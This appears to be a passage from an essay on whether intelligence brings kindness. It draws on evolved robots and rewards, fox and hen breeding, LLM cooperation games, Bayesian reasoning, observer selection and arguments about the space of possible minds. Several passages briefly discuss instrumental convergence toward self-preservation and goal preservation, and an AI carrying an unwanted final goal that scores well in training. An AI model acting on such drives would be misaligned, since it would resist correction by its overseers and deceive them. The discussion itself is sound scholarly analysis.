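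This fits instrumental convergence, since a robot can't keep moving quickly for long unless it stays charged. It is less clear whether recharging was a means or an end for the robot itself. Its network combined information about location and battery level, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it wanted to move and recharged for that reason.

Evolution can also remove an ability once it stops mattering. In another experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots evolved against each other for 100 generations. At one stage the predators became so good at catching prey that they usually made a catch before they would have hit a wall, and they lost the ability to avoid walls. The prey then evolved to wait and back away, and the predators later evolved to wait against a wall. Neither side settled on a lasting strategy, because each was selected largely by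 how it did against the other.

### Evolving the reward itself

The networks in these experiments link sensors directly to actions, so the robots' goals are hard to locate. Other researchers have evolved agents that learn during their lives and let evolution determine what the agents find rewarding. This is closer to the way natural selection gives animals proxies such as a taste for sugar.

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (David Ackley and Michael Littman, 1991) describes an early simulation of creatures that lived among plants and predators and reproduced if they gathered enough energy. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good a situation was and stayed the same throughout life, while the other chose actions and learned to bring about situations that the first rated highly. Populations with both inherited ratings and learning lasted longer than those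 with only one.

During one long run, selection at first conserved the genes that made creatures rate plants as good, because creatures that liked plants learned to approach them. Later it conserved the genes for approaching plants from birth. The genes for liking plants then began to vary more freely, since the creatures no longer needed to like plants in order to eat. Similar behaviour can therefore persist while the evaluations that once produced it change, which makes it risky to infer an animal's final goals from its behaviour.

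Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem more generally in 2010. They distinguish fitness, which measures how well an agent's whole life goes by evolution's standard, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments in which the agent might live:

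r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)].

Here R is the set of rewards the agent could have, h is the history of its life when it learns from reward r, F(h) is its fitness over that life, and E is the average. Because R includes a reward that copies fitness, the best reward can never do worse than that one and may do better.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, but the bird can see it only when they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The researchers compared three rewards, each over 200 sampled environments.

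| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only, as in the fitness measure | 1.1 |
| None, so that the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| The best found, mainly for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one with no reward at all. It planned with a model of the world that had no memory, so the model kept predicting food where the bird had already eaten, and the bird got stuck. Adding a reward for doing things it had not done recently kept it moving from corridor to corridor. The best reward gave this novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147. The resulting bird was mainly curious and mildly interested in food, even though the researchers scored it solely by the worms it ate.

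In their other experiment, an agent could open boxes that contained food. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward still made opening a box preferable to being hungry without opening one, so the agent spent that half opening boxes and learning its way between them, which prepared it for when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

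The best reward differs from fitness because the agent is limited. It may not live long enough to learn everything, or may be unable to remember what it needs. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do better to value only its number of descendants. That agent resembles the mind Yudkowsky describes, which wants only to spread its genes. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the same reasoning to designers, who can compensate for an agent's limits by giving it goals that differ from their own.

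This supports the biased-sample argument in a second way. Evolved drives may reflect the particular weaknesses of the brains that natural selection acted on, as well as what it favoured. A mind with a better memory or a longer life might do well on the same fitness measure with different drives. But engineered minds have limits too, so the result gives no reason to expect them to lack such drives.

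The evidence has two gaps. Singh and colleagues found their rewards by computer search, trying 54,000 of them in the box experiment, rather than by breeding a population. Their agents also lived alone, so neither experiment could have produced a prosocial drive. Wang and colleagues applied evolved rewards to the problem of altruism in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018).

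### What simple agents leave out

*After 150 years of watching* argues that if deceptive behaviour can emerge in machines as simple as the signalling robots, deception alone is not a sign of a sophisticated mind. The paper suggests comparing how complex the deception is and how many different contexts an animal can use it in. Similarly, kind behaviour alone is not a sign of a prosocial drive. A robot with 33 connections that gives up its food reward is altruistic by the biologists' definition, which refers only to costs and benefits. But a prosocial drive is a final goal, and there is little reason to think the robot wants anything.

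Using a set of categories for robot models, Winfield rates the biological relevance of the token-pushing experiment as medium, because it represents social animals in general and no particular species. He does not consider that a defect. A model of no particular animal can apply to many if the result depends on features they share. The effect of relatedness on helping seems to depend on such features, since it appears in the mathematics, in robots with different tasks and in the families of many animals. The finding that curiosity was worth nearly seven times as much as eating depends much more on how that experiment's three corridors were laid out.

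Richard Lenski, a microbiologist who works with both bacteria and Avida, told O'Neill that experiments with Avida are both real evolution and a model of it. Ray said he had never intended Tierra as a model, and presented it as another instance of life. These replies answer the complaint that the experiments are merely simulations, but not the concern about complexity. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary ecologist, told O'Neill that even his bacteria in test tubes interact in ways too complicated to program. In the experiments above, the researchers decided what counted as food, whether robots could recognise one another and what a robot could give away. The results show what selection does with those options, but not how often they would arise in a less restricted world.

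### Breeding foxes and hens

Animal breeding avoids some of these limits because it selects among real brains. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter regularly offered food to each young fox while trying to stroke it, and later graded its response. The experimenters usually let no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females breed.

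By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human contact that the researchers added a new category for them. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time of Trut's report, after 30 to 35 generations. The researchers did not train the foxes, and they kept the foxes' contact with people brief. They bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and moved some pups and embryos between mothers of different lines. From this work, Trut estimated that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive responses was genetic.

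The best-known criticism concerns the foxes' origin. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Kathryn Lord and colleagues, 2020) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. The founders were therefore not wild, and earlier breeders may already have favoured foxes that were easy to handle. The paper also found that some of the spotted coats and other physical traits that had made the experiment famous existed before it began. This undermines the claim that selection for tameness alone produces a whole set of dog-like features. It does much less damage to the finding that matters here, that the share of friendly foxes rose while people selected for friendliness. But the foxes' breeding history makes the speed of that rise a poor guide to how fast a wild species would respond.

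The foxes also bear on the link between intelligence and sociability. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) hid food and pointed to it. Pups from the tame line followed these gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than pups from a line not bred for tameness. The breeders had not selected for this skill. One explanation is that less fearful animals pay more attention to people, so selection for a social motive revealed an ability that was already there. If so, an observer who noticed that the friendlier foxes seemed cleverer would be wrong to conclude that cleverness had made them friendly.

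Hens are a closer parallel to the robots selected by colony. Hens in crowded cages often peck one another to death, so a breeder who keeps only the best individual layers may favour birds that do well at their neighbours' expense. William Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed related hens together and kept or rejected whole groups. Between the second and fourth generations, yearly deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

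Hens in the same cage were related, so the experiment doesn't separate selection by group from selection for helping kin. Floreano and colleagues separated the two in their robots and found that either kind of selection alone produced useful signals. The egg and death figures also don't show that the hens came to care about one another. Hens that were less aggressive, less easily frightened or less inclined to peck at feathers would have produced the same figures. Breeding uses more complicated minds than robot experiments do, but researchers still have to infer the animals' motives. Breeding also starts with drives that natural selection has already produced, and adjusts their strength.

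### Selecting among language-model agents

Selection can act on copied behaviour as well as on genes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that copy behaviour from one another, and reports that they can evolve to risk their own survival for robots they share information with. Copied behaviour can act like a shared gene, because a robot that helps others with the same behaviour helps that behaviour spread. Similar experiments are possible with language models, which can read and adapt one another's strategies.

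Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran one of the first such experiments in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents played a game in which one could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Givers had some information about how recipients had treated others. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents replaced the rest. The new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

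All the agents in a population used the same language model, and the choice of model greatly affected the results. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more resources than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn ended with more than those of GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, only the Claude populations used this to increase their resources further. Results also varied between runs of the same model. These models are long out of date, so the ranking is of historical interest only, but the design shows how selection among language models differs from selection among robots. The robots started from random networks, and differences in the selection criteria explained the differences between treatments. Here the outcomes differed even though the criteria were the same, so much of the difference must come from what the models had learned before the experiment.

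Later studies have had similar results. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?* (2025), Richard Willis and colleagues asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated game in which each player gains by exploiting the other. They then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model had written them.

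In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) placed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolving populations alongside standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it worked poorly, and Anthropic's readily resumed cooperating after an opponent defected.

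Selection in these experiments changed which strategies, or how many copies of each player, remained in the population, but it never changed the models' weights. A strategy of rewarding generous partners can therefore spread without any agent acquiring a new final goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected nearly 32,000 explanations that models gave for their moves, and many included reasoning about how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. If those explanations reflect how the models chose, at least some of their cooperation was instrumental, like that of the shopkeeper who is honest only to keep customers.

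## What can evolved minds tell us about minds made in other ways?

Experimenters can change the selection pressure on robots and hens, but nobody can rerun human evolution without social life. So to find out whether intelligence itself brings kindness, people mostly have to reason from the intelligent animals that already exist. How much we can learn from those animals depends on what each explanation of their kindness predicts.

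### Comparing two explanations

The intelligence hypothesis holds that intelligence itself brings prosocial drives, whatever process produced the mind. The social-selection hypothesis holds that natural selection brings them, in species whose members gain by helping one another or by keeping a good reputation. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift someone's belief between the two:

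odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the intelligence hypothesis divided by its probability under the social-selection hypothesis.

Suppose that under both hypotheses, an intelligent social animal has a 0.9 probability of having prosocial drives. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so someone who started with even odds between the hypotheses would still have even odds after observing an animal with these drives. Observing a hundred more would make no difference, because each would multiply the odds by 1.

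A mind made without social selection would be much more informative. Suppose the probability that this mind will be prosocial is 0.9 under the intelligence hypothesis and 0.1 under the social-selection hypothesis.

| Observation | Probability if intelligence brings prosocial drives | Probability if social selection brings them | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the intelligence hypothesis, starting from 50% |
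|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evolved social animal has prosocial drives | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| A mind made without social selection has them | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| A mind made without social selection lacks them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | 10% |

Current language models are imperfect examples of minds that didn't evolve, because they learned from human writing. If the probability that a model would pick up prosocial drives from text were 0.8 under the social-selection hypothesis and 0.9 under the alternative, observing a kind model would give a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

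Aaronson's evidence from the history of education also gives a ratio close to 1. According to a reply in the discussion of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, most people already have some moral goals. If so, both hypotheses predict that education would help to end slavery.

In practice, the two probabilities for social animals are unlikely to be exactly equal. If they were 0.95 and 0.85, each animal would give a ratio of about 1.12. The ratios from ten independent cases would multiply to about 3, which would raise belief in the intelligence hypothesis from 50% to 75%. Weak evidence can add up this way, but only if the cases are independent.

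### Why related species count as fewer cases

Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and humans are all intelligent and live in groups. If they inherited both traits from a common ancestor, the combination arose only once, and treating each species as a separate case would count the same event four times.

Biologists face this problem whenever they compare species. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* gives a hypothetical example in which researchers travel from island to island, find beetles with similar bodies, and conclude that the shape suits a particular way of feeding. If the beetles all inherited the shape from a common ancestor, another island adds little support. Treating such beetles as independent evidence is called phylogenetic pseudoreplication. As *The evolution of same-sex sexual behaviour in mammals* explains, two traits can show a statistically significant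 association even when only one or very few evolutionary changes produced the whole pattern.

Treating related species as unrelated can cause large errors. *Gene expression of functionally-related genes coevolves across fungal species* reports tests on simulated data in which the traits had evolved independently. An ordinary correlation test, which ignored how the species were related, wrongly found a link in 20.9% of cases, compared with 2.6% for a method that took account of their family tree.

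*Ancestral Reconstruction* describes a remedy called independent contrasts, which the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed. A researcher takes two closely related species and subtracts one's measurements from the other's. The difference reflects only what has changed since the two lineages split. The researcher repeats this for other pairs, chosen so that no two comparisons share a branch of the family tree. If the lineages that gained more intelligence also tended to gain more sociability, the association has appeared several times rather than once.

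Intelligence has evolved separately in a few distant lineages. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) dates the last common ancestor of humans and elephants to about 100 million years ago, and that of humans and crows to about 300 million years ago. It cites a review that argues elephants are comparable to non-human great apes in their empathy, tool use and sense of number. Crows deceive one another to protect their food stores. If apes, elephants and crows count as three independent cases, multiplying the ratio of 1.12 across them gives only 1.4, which raises belief in the intelligence hypothesis from 50% to 58%.

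Separate origins solve the problem of shared ancestry, but natural selection still shaped the ancestors of apes, elephants and crows, and all three lineages had social lives. If both hypotheses predict prosocial drives equally well in such animals, a fourth or fifth separate origin would not favor either hypothesis.

### Predicting beyond the range of the data

A pattern that fits every known case can also fail outside the range of those cases. Suppose someone measures a quantity y at three values of x and finds that y is 0 when x is 0, 1 when x is 1, and 3 when x is 3. The straight line y = x fits perfectly. So does the curve

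y = x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 3).

The two formulas nearly agree between the measurements. For example, at x = 2 the line gives 2 and the curve gives 1.8. They diverge at larger values of x. At x = 10 the line gives 10 and the curve 73, and at x = 200 the line gives 200 and the curve 784,260. We can't tell from the measurements which formula is right, so a prediction for x = 200 depends almost entirely on which one the person chose.

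King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved more generally that the farther a prediction lies from the data, the more it depends on the choice of statistical model. They warn that even a model that fits the data well can give conclusions that rest on speculative assumptions, which few people would defend if they noticed them.

Before AI, every known intelligent mind had evolved by natural selection, so there were no other minds to compare. Someone who expects kindness in minds that didn't evolve and someone who expects none can both fully account for the animal evidence. Studying more animals would not settle their disagreement. A good understanding of how brains produce sympathy might, but nobody has one yet.

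Engineered minds may vary in how closely they resemble the evolved minds we have evidence about. Bostrom suggests that a detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying process or later changes could corrupt them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argued that AI designs would probably resemble humans because human minds are "our only real model of general intelligence". Whether developers build minds close to human ones depends on more than the size of the space of possible minds. If they do, applying human evidence to those minds will require less extrapolation.

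### What differences among evolved minds can show

Some differences among evolved minds bear on the intelligence hypothesis. A single highly intelligent person without sympathy would refute the claim that intelligence always brings it. Armstrong lists scientists whose ethics ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to the cruelty of Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Such cases leave open the weaker claim that intelligence makes sympathy more likely.

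The philosopher Peter Railton defends something like the weaker claim. According to Dung, Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. Dung replies that understanding what is right differs from wanting to do it, and that intelligence and final goals could be linked in humans but not in AI.

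Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet they live mostly alone, so a fair degree of intelligence can evolve without much social life. But no known solitary animal is as intelligent as a human, so we can't learn from octopuses what such an animal would care about.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Evolutionary evidence about minds is also subject to an observer selection effect, a bias separate from the selection filter. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom object that evolution's success on Earth does not show that creating such intelligence was easy.

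They compare two possibilities. Under what they call Non-hard Intelligence, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every evolved species that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to ask.

How to reason about this depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a story. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

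One principle, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class. A reference class is the set of cases someone uses to estimate a probability for a new case, and here it is everyone in the rooms. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1% of people are if it lands tails. Being in one of those ten rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

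Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses in which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so tails is a hundred times as likely before you learn your room number. Learning the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, which makes them even again.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence, because it would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable. They recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence.

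Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we cannot infer from human evolution whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so we need other evidence. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) argues that only evolutionary steps off the human ancestral line can be judged probable, and gives octopuses as an example. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Learning, memory and tool use evolved more than once from that starting point, so they were probably not extremely hard to evolve.

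This evidence is limited because the wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once and may have been unusually easy to build on. Shulman says in his slides that animal intelligence leaves three possibilities: human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve, the step to it from the level of chimpanzees, crows or octopuses is hard, or the common ancestor's brain evolved by luck.

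The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. Shulman and Bostrom describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligence requires several hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. On planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that the last one has happened by a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly four-fifths of Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of these planets would have completed them that early. With hundreds, it would be extraordinarily unlikely.

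Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats this conclusion and counts the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence. This evidence may be unbiased in the sense that observers were not bound to find it, but it is only about minds that natural selection made.

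Shulman and Bostrom asked how difficult intelligence is to produce, which is a different question from what intelligent minds want. Intelligence could evolve on every habitable planet and always come with sympathy because living in social groups favoured both. Or it could be extremely rare but produce sympathy wherever it appeared, in machines as well as animals.

The two biases may still overlap. Building telescopes and comparing theories take cooperation, so perhaps only social species ever come to ask why they are kind. In that case, any species that asked would find sociability in its own history, whether or not intelligence tends to produce it.

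### Are billions of people a better sample?

Quintin Pope, who studies how people and AI systems acquire values, argues that we should not look to human evolution for evidence about AI. He mainly wants to understand how a trained mind's goals relate to the signal that trained it. He says human evolution provides one case of this, whereas each of the billions of people alive has learned values from a somewhat different upbringing, with a somewhat different brain.

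In Pope's account, natural selection shaped human values indirectly, through the way people learn and the reward circuitry that makes some experiences pleasant and others painful. Each person's values then develop from experience. He argues that if we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, facts about evolution add nothing to a prediction of that person's values. Pope thinks that training an AI is more like this kind of learning than like evolution. He roughly assigned 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evidence from human evolution and the rest to other sources. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

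Human learning is also more practical to use as evidence, because researchers can observe it today and sometimes experiment on it, whereas they can only reconstruct the pressures on early humans. Pope accepts that human learners occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but argues that a single evolutionary history is an even narrower sample.

Billions of observations can contain surprisingly little information if they resemble one another. When every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ, a sample of n gives an average only as precise as the following number of independent observations would:

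n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, 8 billion people count as about 10 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 2. Adding more people barely helps, because the number of independent cases can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Here the correlation measures how much more alike two people are than two minds drawn from the whole range of interest. If Bostrom is right that human minds form a tight cluster, the correlation is high, and all of humanity may count as little more than one case for conclusions about that whole range.

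The formula applies to estimates of what minds are like on average, and Pope's sample is much better suited to comparing people with each other. Suppose two people have similar brains, but only one grew up with a beloved dog. If people with that history usually care more about dogs, their shared biology cannot explain the difference. Such comparisons can show how experience turns into values in a mind with human reward circuitry.

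Human learners cannot show what happens without human reward circuitry. A reader asked Pope about a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up in human society. Pope replied that the snake would probably learn to value very different things from a human with the same experiences, because its reward circuitry would be different. But human reward circuitry is a product of natural selection. If it is what makes human children responsive to smiles, company and approval, then the selection filter affects all of the billions of learners in the sample.

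The earlier calculation gives the same result. Suppose that under the intelligence hypothesis, any capable learner will develop sympathy, while under the social-selection hypothesis, a learner also needs reward circuitry of roughly the human kind. Both hypotheses predict sympathy in nearly everyone who has that circuitry, so observing it in an ordinary person gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. People with unusual circuitry would be more informative, particularly if they were highly intelligent and had ordinary upbringings.

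All human learners also began as helpless children who depended on others, and nearly all grew up among people of roughly equal strength. Some people come to care about animals that could never repay or threaten them, so human learning can produce concern for the powerless. But we can hardly tell from humans whether the same kind of learning would produce that concern in a learner that had never depended on anyone.

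Pope's other reply is that the minds people build may not be so far from human ones. According to a reader's summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he expects AI systems to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn from human writing. If so, the human evidence becomes more relevant because the minds are similar, and the number of human learners adds little.

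### Losing evidence for a link is not evidence against it

Given the selection filter, the coupling of intelligence and prosocial drives is no longer evidence for a necessary link between them, but the filter isn't evidence that no link exists. In the same way, if you find your lawn wet in the morning and then learn that the sprinkler ran all night, the wet lawn is no longer evidence that it rained, but it may still have rained. The probability of rain goes back to the one in the weather forecast.

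The earlier numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone starts with even odds but mistakenly thinks the social-selection hypothesis gives only a 0.3 probability of finding prosocial drives in intelligent social animals. The likelihood ratio seems to be 0.9/0.3, or 3, so belief in the intelligence hypothesis rises to 75%. The probability that a mind made without social selection will be prosocial is then

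0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

When the person corrects 0.3 to 0.9, belief in the intelligence hypothesis falls back to 50%, and the prediction becomes

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

It would fall to 0.1 only if we were certain that the social-selection hypothesis is true, and the coupling gives us no reason to be certain.

Evidence for a necessary link between intelligence and goals would have to come from how intelligence works. Dung argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using almost any reward. If only some rewards worked, high ability would at least restrict the goals such a system could have.

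## Should we reason about all possible minds or those likely to be built?

The calculations above gave a mind made without social selection a 0.1 probability of being prosocial, assuming that social selection produces prosocial drives. That number is not based on evidence about animals. Some writers would defend a low figure by arguing that human-like minds fill a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so a new mind will probably fall outside that part. Their critics reply that people will not choose which minds to build at random.

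### Ten yes-or-no features

Suppose a mind's design consists of ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it gets bored or remembers individuals. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible designs. Only one of them, the human-like design, matches people on every feature. If all the designs are equally likely, its probability is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the way engineers build minds always gives eight of the features their human form and leaves the other two open. Only four designs can result, so if they are equally likely, the human-like one has a probability of 25%. But if the process always gives even one of the eight a non-human form, that probability is zero. A process can also favour some designs without ruling any out, for instance by giving each feature a 90% chance of taking its human form.

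| What the building process does | Designs that can result | Probability of the human-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves all ten features to chance | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Settles eight features the human way | 4 | 25% |
| Settles eight features, at least one of them the other way | 4 | 0% |
| Gives each feature a 90% chance of the human setting | 1,024 | 35% |

The space has 1,024 designs in every row. A set of possibilities has no probabilities until someone chooses a weighting, a rule that gives each possibility its share of the total.

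The answer also depends on how closely we require a mind to resemble a human one. A mind might care about people without resembling them in every respect. If only three of the ten features mattered for kindness, and we weighted all designs equally, the probability of a mind having all three would be 12.5%.

The probabilities that equal weights produce depend on how the possibilities are described, so equal weights are not a neutral choice even for someone who knows nothing. If the list of motives has two entries, "cares about people" and "does not", each gets 50%. If the second entry is replaced by 99 other things a mind might care about, caring about people gets 1%. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this problem with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle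 drawn inside the circle with its corners on the edge.

- If we pick the line's two endpoints at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads the probability evenly over something. The question has no answer until we know how the line is drawn, and questions about a random mind have no answer until we know how the mind is chosen.

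### Which weighting?

Treating every possible design as equally likely describes almost nothing that engineers do. According to Gyges in *Counting Arguments and AI*, the closest equivalent would be to set a neural network's weights at random and never train it. Such a network outputs noise or nothing at all. Most possible designs would not be minds.

Another weighting favours minds with short descriptions. Suppose a computer reads a string of 20 random bits, with every string equally likely, and stops as soon as it has read a complete instruction. A 5-bit instruction leaves 15 bits free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, strings begin with it, while only 32 begin with a given 15-bit instruction. Each extra bit halves an instruction's probability, so the 5-bit instruction is 1,024 times as likely as the 15-bit one.

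If human values take longer to describe than the goal of counting grains of sand, this weighting favours the sand-counter. But the length of a description depends on the language. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a capable model will need concepts such as honesty and human values anyway to understand its work. To have one of them as a goal, it only needs a pointer to that concept. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any of them. At one bit per parameter, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

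If simplicity matters only because simpler goals take up less space, a difference of 50 bits is negligible. But if training halved a goal's probability for every extra bit, a goal that needed 50 more bits would be about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) takes seriously the worry that a network biased towards simple solutions might settle on a cruder alternative, even when its training data uniquely specify the intended behaviour.

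The remaining weighting follows what developers want and can make. A mind's weight is the probability that a given team will use a given method, multiplied by the probability that the method will produce that mind, summed over all teams and methods. This is the right weighting for prediction because it describes how minds will actually come about, but it is also the hardest to calculate. We know a fair amount about what developers want, and much less about which final goals their methods produce.

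### What a billion binary choices can show

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* restates Yudkowsky's argument from the width of the space, using at least a billion binary design choices instead of a trillion bits. That allows at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, so a claim about every possible mind again has at least that many chances to be false.

A "chance" here means a case in which the claim could fail, not a probability. Every design needs energy to run, for example, and considering more designs doesn't produce an exception. The argument shows how much a universal claim has to cover. Someone who says that all sufficiently intelligent minds would be kind needs a reason that applies to every design, as a proof about triangles applies to every triangle. A long list of kind minds would not be enough, especially if they all came from the same small region of possible designs.

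We can infer much less about typical minds from the argument, as Arbital acknowledges. Arbital adds that if most designs have a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual one that lacks it. The width of the space therefore supports the hope of building a kind machine as much as the fear of an unkind one. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky concluded that people should discuss how a mind's particular makeup causes what it does, because some other design will do it differently. That advice favours studying the details of how developers build minds over counting possible minds.

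Gyges thinks Yudkowsky's confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone still depends on counting possible minds. He compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have arisen by chance. Mutation is random, but selection keeps what works and builds on it. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get one by modifying the other, which is far easier than building it from scratch. AI developers also start from what they have, mostly human data and earlier models.

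The comparison with proteins is a good reply to anyone who treats a trained model as a random draw. It is weaker against someone who agrees that training is a powerful filter but doubts that it filters for the right thing. Natural selection found working proteins because organisms without them died, whereas a model with an unwanted final goal may score as well in training as any other. Gyges grants that training with nothing human in the data or the objective would produce few human-like values, so his optimism also depends on the training method.

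### Bostrom's routes to predicting goals

Bostrom thought AI could be predictable despite the orthogonality thesis, and he described three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want or do. Each amounts to giving some possible minds more weight than others.

If designers can give an agent a particular goal and ensure that the agent keeps it, we can predict the goal from what they want. We can also predict an agent's motives when it inherits them, as when a digital copy of a human brain keeps that person's motives. Language models may inherit human motives more loosely, through text. A third basis for prediction is instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence and to avoid losing the goal, so we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants. Bostrom expects this to work better for more intelligent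 agents, which are more likely to notice such reasons.

Shared instrumental reasons could occasionally produce something like a prosocial drive. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if partners can't trust it. It might then choose to make keeping its commitments a final goal and let partners verify the change. This would work only if partners could inspect its goals, and it would give the agent no reason to care about anyone too weak to offer a deal.

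Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build than human ones is also a claim about which minds are likely to be built. It applies best when a programmer has to write the goal down. A network trained on human text already represents kindness in some form, and nobody knows how to write either a simple goal or a human one directly into its weights. How easily developers can score a goal may now matter more than how easily they can describe it. They can check automatically whether code passes a test, but they have no comparable check for whether an assistant is kind.

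Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not impossibly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal for which no efficient machine could exist. They must also believe that a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning or course of evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they do seem hard to defend.

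For machines that people could actually build, he argues only that high intelligence would constrain their goals extremely little. One of his reasons is that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal a human has had, and those goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's.

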